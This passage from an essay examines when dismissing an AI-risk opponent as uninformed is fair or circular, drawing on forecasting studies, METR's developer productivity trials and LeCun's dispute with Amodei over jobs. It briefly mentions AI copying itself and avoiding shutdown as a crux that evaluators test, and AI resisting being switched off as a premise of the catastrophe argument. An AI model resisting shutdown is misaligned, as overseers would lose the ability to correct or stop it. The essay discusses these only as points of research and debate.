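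Newcomers were by far the most likely to become more alarmed, which fits the idea that learning the arguments produces agreement. People who had heard the arguments before moved less, as expected. But if the arguments had a lasting effect, those people should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. Kestin and Soares instead found no significant relationship between familiarity and people's estimates before the event. After it, the more familiar people gave lower estimates than the less familiar ones.

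The evidence is thin. The audience was already sympathetic, with 93% agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Newcomers who attend a talk with such a title are probably more worried than other newcomers, which could hide a real effect of familiarity. Only two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates. Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers, and nobody surveyed the audience again a month later. An audience that heard a sceptic argue for an hour might have moved the other way.

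### Eight weeks with the other side

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. Researchers could test this by giving participants more time and more exposure to the arguments.

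In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had people who disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI study and discuss the arguments for eight weeks, as they report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their reasons well. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others who knew the field. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics read a long series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this may be the most important century, and most of them questioned AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group in which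 they had to summarise each other's views.

At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants wrote that the best sceptical arguments were that extinction would require many unlikely steps, that killing every human is extremely hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The sceptics gave the same reasons. For the opposing case, the sceptics listed rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence and the pressure on companies to be careless, all of which the concerned participants had listed too.

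This resembles an ideological Turing test but is less strict, because the researchers compared the lists themselves instead of having a judge guess who wrote each one. Some participants still thought that the other side misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than the ability to summarise an argument, and that it may take longer to reach. That may be so, but anyone who says that the sceptics lacked it needs a way to detect it that doesn't depend on whether they come to agree.

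The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 170 times.

Persuasion explained little of even this small convergence. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after the release of the language model GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates for substantive reasons and four lowered them. If understanding the case for danger made people accept it, 80 hours of work should have raised the sceptics' estimates substantially. The concerned participants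 successfully described the sceptical case, but their estimates didn't come near the sceptics' either.

The study undermines the claim that understanding the case for danger, or the case against it, always persuades people. But it can't show how often learning the arguments persuades people in general, because the researchers chose participants who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already kept their opinion through one tournament. Doubters who would have changed their minds after reading a good essay may have done so before anyone could recruit them.

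If misunderstanding wasn't the main cause, something else was keeping the groups apart. The researchers asked participants to look for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, averaged over the possible answers.

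Sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations of AI seeking power or to the development of lethal technologies, while the concerned participants cared more about whether alignment research was succeeding. An experiment that settled one group's doubts might therefore not persuade the other. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds, which is roughly how people following Elga's rule would behave.

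The sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed much less about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outdo people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. For a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and widespread misery, the medians were 30% among sceptics and 40% among the concerned. Much of the disagreement was about how fast change would come. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

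The disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics began from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned participants began from what happened to many large animals once humans arrived, and were more willing to trust an argument with several steps. Someone can be wrong about which is the better guide, but reading more about AI safety may not show them that, because the two groups would read the same material with different ideas of what counts as good evidence. Not all the sceptics were dismissive, and one remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

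*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) is the journal version of the study. By the time it was published, some of the forecasts from the 2022 tournament could be checked. The superforecasters had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up that September found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress. These errors are a fair reason to trust both groups' timing less, especially the superforecasters', because they are errors however AI eventually affects us. They are much weaker evidence for the concerned group's 20% estimate, since the tournament's experts and superforecasters had often agreed about short-term developments while disagreeing about extinction.

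Opponents who work together often still disagree afterwards, even in fields where experiments are easier. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars who had run joint studies with their intellectual opponents said whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Several said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, which improved their understanding without eliminating either theory.

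### Skill with coding tools

A similar dispute concerns whether AI helps programmers. People who find AI coding tools unhelpful often hear that they lack the skill to use them. This may be true of a particular person, but the reply is circular if the only sign of skill is that the tools helped.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that measured both how AI tools affected developers' speed and how developers thought they did. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and tasks took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut the time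 by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. A developer's impression that the tools help is therefore poor evidence that they do, and poor evidence of skill.

The programmer Simon Willison noted that 56% of the participants had never used Cursor before, and that the one developer with more than 50 hours of experience had worked faster with AI. He suspected that the trial mainly reflected the time it takes to learn the tool. This hypothesis is reasonable and not circular, because anyone can count hours of practice without knowing how fast the person worked.

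Becker and colleagues found that nearly all the developers (93%) had used language models before, and that the 44% who had used Cursor slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Leaving out up to the first eight AI tasks for each developer made little difference, and there was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of practice. Only the developer Willison mentioned had more than 50 hours, and that developer's tasks showed a speedup of roughly 25%.

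Then a second developer told the researchers that the original answers were mistaken and that the correct figure for earlier Cursor experience was more than 100 hours. This developer had been slower with AI. Adding this developer's tasks to the group with over 50 hours moves the group's estimated speedup from about 25% to about zero. Two people can't settle whether long practice helps. But the correction was possible only because experience was defined as hours of use. If it had been defined as getting faster with AI, the second developer would have counted as inexperienced, and the hypothesis would have looked as good as before.

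There were other signs that clumsy use wasn't the whole explanation. *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, on LessWrong, points out that 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better Cursor users by the end. It adds that the outside experts who forecast the result had been told that only a quarter of the developers knew Cursor, and still predicted a substantial speedup. If inexperience were such an obvious explanation, they should have allowed for it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* quotes Quentin Anthony, the developer who did speed up, as saying that the benefit is very weakly correlated with how good someone is as a developer. He put more weight on habits, such as continuing to ask the model for a solution it is unlikely to find. An observer could look for that habit in a screen recording without knowing how long the task took.

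METR began a second experiment in August 2025, using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The uncertainty range for each estimate extends to a 9% slowdown. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

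So the people who thought most highly of the tools were the most likely to be missing from the data, much as sceptics may have been missing from Field's. In response, METR started redesigning the study, perhaps with shorter experiments, better pay or fixed tasks. It also concluded that developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. A developer who gave up on the tools in early 2025 may have judged them correctly but be wrong about the current ones. You can check by asking which tools she last tried, and when.

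## How to tell a fair discount from a circular one

Hours of use are a neutral measure of experience with coding tools, but people who say that an opponent doesn't understand AI rarely offer such a measure. Five questions can help you find out whether they have one, and the same questions work equally well on an accusation you are about to make yourself.

### Can you name the missing knowledge without mentioning the conclusion?

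In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson explained why he discounted some people's excitement about AI. People who don't know the field well are tempted to conclude from AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the world's best Go players, that human-level AI is almost here. Someone who has worked on many kinds of AI problem, he said, would admire AlphaGo and then list the assumptions that made its task easier.

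Hanson thought these people were wrong about when human-level AI would arrive, but he described what they lacked in terms that don't depend on the date. You could ask one of them to write the list, and a good list might mention that both players see the whole board, that the rules never change and that nobody disputes who won. Someone who expects human-level AI next year can write this as well as someone who expects it in 200 years. If Hanson had said only that they "don't appreciate how far away it is", they could have satisfied him only by giving a later date.

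You can check your description of the required knowledge by imagining that a teacher who has never heard of the dispute has to write an exam on it. The teacher could write one on the history of automation or how neural networks learn, but not on "how hard alignment really is" without first deciding how hard it is. Yudkowsky's requirement that a peer be able to write *AGI Ruin* unprompted has the same fault. Even with a good description, you need evidence that a particular person lacks the knowledge, such as a wrong answer.

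### Could someone have that knowledge and still disagree?

Hanson added that he would be very surprised to hear anyone with broad experience of AI say that human-level AI was almost here. That prediction could turn out to be false. It would have become circular only if he had met such a person and decided, for that reason alone, that their experience was narrower than it looked. You can often tell which kind of claim someone is making by asking them to name an informed person who disagrees.

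A discussion on LessWrong includes a good example of a fair discount. One participant found Yudkowsky's and Soares's arguments compelling but had lowered their own estimate of doom, by perhaps 30%, because intelligent people disagreed. Someone replied that most of the intelligent critics hadn't thought about the subject in depth and were attacking garbled versions of the arguments. Someone else, apparently the first participant, answered that this was true of the psychologist Steven Pinker and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who said things like "just unplug it" and "why would it be evil?", but not of Hanson or MacAskill, who had thought carefully about the arguments and still disagreed.

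The commenter discounted Pinker and Tyson for what they had reportedly said, not for their optimism. The discount is still provisional, since "just unplug it" could be a short version of an informed objection. But the commenter also counted the informed critics' disagreement as evidence, which matters because acknowledging that some critics are informed means little if their views are then ignored.

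Another comment in the discussion shows how an accuser could disqualify critics already named as informed. The commenter calls Hanson "weird" for calmly accepting a grim future in which competition erodes human values, and describes MacAskill as someone who believes the risk is real but thinks alignment is easy. Even if both descriptions are accurate, neither identifies an argument that Hanson or MacAskill has failed to understand. An accuser who rules out critics for having unusual values or for sharing some of the worry may soon have no informed critics left.

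Some people can't name an informed dissenter because of whom they choose to argue with. Hanson complained that people worried about AI were eager to tell a high-status critic that he didn't understand after he made a careless remark at a conference, but neglected the critics who had thought longest about the problem. Anyone who does this will mostly meet uninformed dissent, and may conclude that there is no other kind. The same can happen to a sceptic who knows the case for worry only from headlines. In a few subjects, though, informed people all agree, and an accuser can't name an informed dissenter because there isn't one.

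### Do you also discount people who agree without it?

Hanson suggested asking people who are worried about AI how many of those who agree with them share their reasons. He had recently run a Twitter poll on why democracy is good, and the answers were split fairly evenly among the four reasons he offered. If most people who fear AI think their own reason is unusual, he said, they have no common argument to convince the world, only a shared conclusion and whatever authority they have as a group.

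This may be too harsh, because people who reach a conclusion for different reasons are less likely to have made the same mistake. But if each thinks the others' reasons are bad, each should regard most of the support for the conclusion as worthless.

Hanson's question also helps expose a one-sided discount. Suppose 100 people believe AI is dangerous and 100 do not, and an accuser says the doubters don't understand instrumental convergence. Suppose 30 of the believers and 20 of the doubters can explain it. If the accuser ignores only the 80 doubters who can't, 100 believers and 20 doubters remain, and 83% of "informed" people seem to be worried. If the accuser applies the same test to everyone, 30 believers and 20 doubters remain, and the share falls to 60%, a much smaller majority. Field's survey suggests the difference could matter in practice, since most people on both sides of the question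 about off switches didn't know scalable oversight well.

### Did you choose the standard before you knew their opinion?

An expert on AI might have a doctorate in the subject, published papers, experience building large systems, knowledge of the safety literature, or a good record of forecasting. Suppose half of all experts have each of these, and having one doesn't make a person more likely to have another. The chance that an expert lacks at least one of the five is then 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. So if you decide which qualification matters after hearing people's opinions, you can find a real shortcoming in almost everyone who disagrees with you, and you have no reason to look for the equally common shortcomings of those who agree.

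Most prominent people have already made their opinions about AI public, so it is too late to choose a standard of expertise without knowing those opinions. The next best option is a test whose result nobody knows yet. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano considers whether Yudkowsky has good intuitions about AI that he can't fully put into words and that twenty years of evidence support. If so, Christiano writes, Yudkowsky should predict better than people who don't share those intuitions. Christiano offers to make his own predictions on any questions Yudkowsky thinks would show this. Because Yudkowsky would choose the questions, he could not easily say afterwards that they tested the wrong thing.

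### Does the missing knowledge bear on the exact question?

Yudkowsky has discussed plans in which the first company to build a powerful and obedient AI uses it to stop others from building a dangerous one, perhaps by restricting access to powerful computers. He appears to think this more realistic than persuading governments to do the same. Christiano replies that this preference requires extreme confidence about the details of politics. He says that someone who knew much more about government than he does might be entitled to that confidence, but that Yudkowsky doesn't seem to know that much.

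This discount rightly gives less weight to Yudkowsky's opinion of what governments can do, but not to his opinion of how dangerous a powerful AI would be. A critic who applied it to everything in *AGI Ruin* would be making a different accusation and would have no evidence for most of it.

Real expertise can also be irrelevant to the point in dispute. Hanson told AI Impacts that he had read a post by Christiano as saying that intelligent machines would worsen the agency problem, the difficulty of getting an agent to act in an employer's interests. Hanson, an economist, objected that research on agency doesn't show that cleverer agents make the problem worse. By Hanson's account, Christiano replied that he had not been describing an agency problem, which baffled Hanson. If Christiano was right about his own post, Hanson's knowledge of the research gave him no advantage on the question the post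 raised.

Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, said that arguments about whether AI will be harmful look much more like economics than like technical arguments about AI. She saw no particular reason to give extra weight to people working on AI safety, except that they had thought about the question a little more than others. Hanson replied that anyone with a good economic argument should let economists criticise it.

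### LeCun on Amodei and jobs

LeCun gave similar advice in April 2026, after Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had predicted that AI could eliminate nearly half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026) quotes LeCun's reply that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing about the effects of technological revolutions on the labour market". LeCun told people to listen not to Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Bengio, Hinton or LeCun himself on this topic, but to economists who had spent their careers on it. On 20 April LeCun (2026) added that Hinton understood the matter even less than Amodei. He recommended Philippe Aghion, Daron Acemoglu, Erik Brynjolfsson, Andrew McAfee and David Autor instead.

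The first post opens with "Dario is wrong". If that were LeCun's only reason for saying that Amodei knows nothing, he would be arguing in a circle. But he named a subject that universities teach and examine, and you can describe it without saying how many jobs AI will destroy. He gave no evidence for the very strong claim that Amodei knows "absolutely nothing" about it. Amodei could refute that claim by answering an economist's questions, without withdrawing his forecast.

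An economist can also meet LeCun's standard and be alarmed. Anton Korinek, a professor of economics on leave at Anthropic, says in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt but that AI "may give us only a few years". In a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists, mentioned in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five net losses and three net growth. Anyone who follows LeCun's advice will therefore hear several answers.

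LeCun thought Amodei's forecast was wrong, but he disqualified himself along with Amodei, so he was also discounting an opinion on his own side. About two weeks later, he broke this rule in an interview with Axios by calling the idea that AI would erase 20% of jobs "ridiculously stupid". He argued that new technologies have historically taken 15 years to deliver the promised productivity gains. Readers can check that claim no matter who makes it, but by his own rule, they should give no weight to his confidence.

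LeCun knew Amodei's forecast before he proposed his standard, so he may have recommended economists he expected to agree with him. Acemoglu later disputed the forecast, saying it may underestimate how complex many office jobs are, according to Kashmir Reader's *Nobel economist challenges Anthropic CEO’s ‘white-collar bloodbath’ prediction* (2026). In July, Brynjolfsson and three colleagues published a statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with large-scale job displacement among the risks. Acemoglu signed it, and MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that the centre's co-directors, who include Autor, did too. LeCun also signed, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see*. This is some evidence that he wasn't just choosing allies, because he could have decided instead that these economists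 no longer counted as reputable.

Signing committed him to little. The statement doesn't estimate how many jobs will be lost, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) explains that the organisers won broad agreement by keeping it short and vague. Another economist, John Cochrane, still objected to it because he thought it urged policymakers to act before they had any idea what they were doing.

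LeCun's discount is weakest in that the knowledge he finds missing, economics, bears on only part of Amodei's forecast. The forecast depends on a technical claim, that AI will soon be able to do most office work, and an economic one, that employers will then cut jobs on a huge scale. Economists know more about the second but have no special knowledge of the first, which is closer to what Amodei, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have studied. Suppose, with invented figures, that Amodei gives the technical claim a probability of 0.9 and the job losses a probability of 0.7 if that claim is true, which makes his forecast 0.63 likely. You could accept LeCun's criticism in full by replacing the 0.7 with an economists' estimate of 0.2, and still use Amodei's 0.9 for the technical claim, which would give 0.18.

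The economists' answers don't always fit the question either. The eight who expected no net change in employment might not reject Amodei's forecast, because half of entry-level office jobs could disappear while enough new jobs appeared elsewhere. Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that he saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). But he was describing the present, while Amodei's forecast was about the next few years. Evidence about young workers is more relevant but mixed. In August the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement, but it also reported that an employment gap for young workers, which it linked to AI, had widened to 19%.

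In the May interview, LeCun separately argued that people should ignore the heads of AI companies because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* (Angelo, 2026) reports this together with his advice to listen to economists. These are different objections, though easily confused, because an expert can have a reason to mislead others and someone with nothing to gain can be ignorant. LeCun objected that Hinton didn't know labour economics, and Hinton had left Google three years earlier. McCrory has the relevant expertise but works for Amodei's company, so only the charge of interest applies to him, and his published view was far less alarming than Amodei's.

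LeCun has an interest too. He is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is building systems meant to overcome the limits he sees in today's models, so he gains if people believe those limits are serious. You can reasonably trust both men a little less because of their interests. But neither an interest nor a gap in someone's education proves that their forecast is false.

### The ideological Turing test

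People debating AI often accuse each other of misunderstanding a view rather than of lacking knowledge of a field. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to test such accusations in a post for Econlib (2011). Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, had told an interviewer that liberals could explain what conservatives think, but conservatives couldn't do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, thought this was self-congratulation, but he liked that people could test the claim. He named his test after Alan Turing's, in which a computer tries to pass for a human.

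Caplan would join an online chat with five liberals with doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question the group for an hour, then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would then try to pass for a libertarian among five real ones, with libertarian readers as judges. If the judges couldn't tell the difference, they would pick the impostor about one time in six. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

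This test is useful against circular dismissal because a person can pass it without changing their mind. Christiano doubts that Yudkowsky could pass it, but Yudkowsky could prove him wrong and remain as pessimistic as ever. Christiano doesn't report any trial of the test, but he gives examples of what he thinks Yudkowsky misses. One is the hope that an AI could practise small, safe tasks millions of times and then combine those skills in a large project. Christiano says that Yudkowsky's rejection of this idea doesn't address the kind of system its supporters have in mind.

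A trial would have to specify which opponents Yudkowsky should imitate. Christiano, Pope and LeCun all think he is too pessimistic, but their reasons differ so much that a good imitation of one would be a poor imitation of another.

The choice of judges also matters. Caplan wanted the judges to be people who held the view, whereas Alignment Forum's *Ideological Turing Tests* describes the aim as fooling outside observers. Outsiders may be easier to fool because they don't know the view well. One of Caplan's readers suspected that a liberal pretending to be a conservative would find it much easier to fool other liberals than to fool conservatives.

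Someone can pass by parroting an argument without understanding why anyone accepts its premises. A person with a good memory could learn the phrases that alarmed people or sceptics use and repeat them convincingly. Judges can make this harder by asking about cases that the well-known texts don't discuss, since someone who has only memorised the phrases will have to guess.

Other people may understand a view and still fail the test. Readers of Caplan's post noted that it is hard to sound convinced of something you don't believe, and that minorities get more practice explaining the majority's views than the majority gets explaining theirs. Caplan admitted he had this kind of advantage, because he had studied Krugman's outlook for his degree, while Krugman would have to learn about libertarianism in his spare time. Suppose half the people who take the test understand the view, and 80% of those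 who understand it pass, compared with 30% of those who don't. Passing then raises the chance that a person understands the view from 50% to 0.40 / 0.55, or 73%. Failing lowers it to 0.10 / 0.45, or 22%, so a single result is informative but shouldn't be treated as final.

Even a perfect score shows only that a person understands a view, not that they judge it well. By 2019 Hanson had been arguing with Yudkowsky about AI for over a decade, and he could explain in detail why a sudden leap in AI's abilities would justify early preparation. He also thought human-level AI was at least a century away, an estimate that now looks much too long. If it is, he made a forecasting mistake despite understanding the arguments very well.

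Caplan argued that if people can explain a position correctly and still reject it, the position is less likely to be true. That is reasonable, but it favors neither side in the AI dispute, because the forecasters who spent eight weeks studying AI risk could state each other's best arguments, and most kept their own opinions.

David Friedman's comment on Caplan's post shows how strange an informed opponent can seem. He recalled that in 1964, when he was a Harvard student supporting Barry Goldwater for president, a friendly stranger asked how he could hold such views. On one issue after another, Friedman gave an argument that the stranger had clearly never heard and couldn't immediately answer. At the end the stranger tentatively asked whether he was defending Goldwater as a joke. Friedman thought the stranger couldn't see how someone clever enough to make those arguments could be stupid enough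 to believe them.

### When agreement is part of competence

Another of Caplan's readers wrote that if someone shows you a proof that one equals five, you don't have to find the line where it divides by zero. You already know the conclusion is false, so the proof must contain a mistake. This is correct, although it resembles a circular dismissal. The reader then recommended ignoring communists and people who warn about global warming in the same way. A second reader objected that he himself had once dismissed libertarianism as obviously wrong, and had changed his mind only when he stopped reasoning like that.

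In arithmetic, other evidence supports dismissing someone who denies a basic sum. A person who sincerely denies that 1 + 1 = 2 will also have trouble counting change or sharing out a bag of apples. You could leave the disputed sum out of an exam and still find that this person can't do arithmetic. Accepting the sum is a good sign of competence because people who pass that exam accept it too.

Much the same is true of settled results in science. A medical school may reasonably refuse to qualify a student who denies that germs cause infections. Doctors once disagreed about this, and they settled it by comparing how patients fared when surgeons cleaned their hands and instruments and when they didn't. Doubters could look at the results. If the believers had instead declared at the start that the doubters knew no medicine and expelled them, the profession would have been just as unanimous but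 would have had much less reason to be.

A medical student might accurately describe all the evidence that germs cause disease and still reject the conclusion, so "he doesn't understand" may be the wrong complaint even in his case. The school should fail him because he is wrong about something well established and would endanger patients.

Elga dismisses the eggplant forecaster because, he says, we reasonably discount opinions outside an appropriate range. In meteorology, a long record of weather sets that range, but AI catastrophe has no such record. Anyone who drew a range that excluded either Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster or the superforecasters' very low estimate would have to rely on their own opinion about the danger.

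A competent person on either side should accept some narrower claims about AI, including those that help their opponents. For example, a program can pursue an objective without having feelings, a chatbot's statement that it is suffering doesn't prove that it suffers, and switching a system off usually gets in the way of its goal.

But these claims don't settle how dangerous AI will be. The point about switching a system off leads to catastrophe only if future systems pursue goals persistently enough to resist and people fail to stop them. Informed people dispute both. Christiano, who accepts much of the case for alarm, is cautious even about one of its technical premises, writing that there is "probably" no reward function that people would be happy for an arbitrarily intelligent AI to pursue as hard as it could. If a specialist who shares the worry says "probably" about that premise, it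 is hard to argue that people must be certain of the whole conclusion to count as competent.

He also contrasts debates about AI with mathematics. Two mathematicians may have opposite intuitions about a theorem, each based on long experience of proving similar ones, but they can settle the matter by the ordinary rules of proof without either first adopting the other's intuition. No such procedure exists for settling whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Experiments may settle more of the narrower claims, and it will then be fair to expect experts to accept those too.

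### The expert who has no time to explain

Experts can't answer everyone who disagrees with them. A researcher might get several emails a week from strangers, some claiming to prove that AI is safe and others that it will kill everyone by a certain date. She deletes most of them after reading one paragraph. She doesn't owe anyone a reply, and she can fairly say that she has better uses for her time.

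She can also say that the next email is probably wrong, if she has a record to support this. Suppose she once read 200 such emails carefully and found a serious mistake in every one. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a chance from past results, puts the chance that the next email is sound at 1 in 202. But this works only if she found the mistakes by checking the reasoning. If she rejected the emails because she disliked their conclusions, her record is a list of 200 disagreements, and relying on it would be bootstrapping. She could keep checking her record by occasionally picking an email at random and reading it carefully.

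Her record also covers only messages of that kind, so she can infer little from it about a critic such as Hanson, who has published his arguments and defended them for years. And it doesn't justify saying that a particular stranger doesn't understand AI, unless she has found his mistake or seen some other sign of ignorance. She can honestly say, "I haven't read this, and most things like it are wrong."

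She might instead refer him to a place where someone has already answered his objection. This saves time and is fair as long as the answer is there. Christiano complained in 2022 that most of Yudkowsky's arguments weren't publicly available in a form that others could examine carefully. Hanson complained that once people worried about AI had won funding and recognition, they stopped engaging with critics and got on with their own work. He thought this made some sense, but said the criticisms had "just been sitting and waiting". People who stop reading objections can't fairly report that nobody has raised a good one.

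Sometimes an expert can't put the reasons for a judgement into words. An experienced radiologist may see that something is wrong with a scan before she can say what it is. Her opinion deserves weight if she has been right about earlier scans in cases where doctors later learned the truth. An AI researcher who feels sure that a critic is missing something, but can't say what, can ask for the same trust if her unexplained judgements have a similar record. Without that record, she can still say that she has considered the critic's view and disagrees. Her listeners can then count her and the critic as one informed person on each side of the question.
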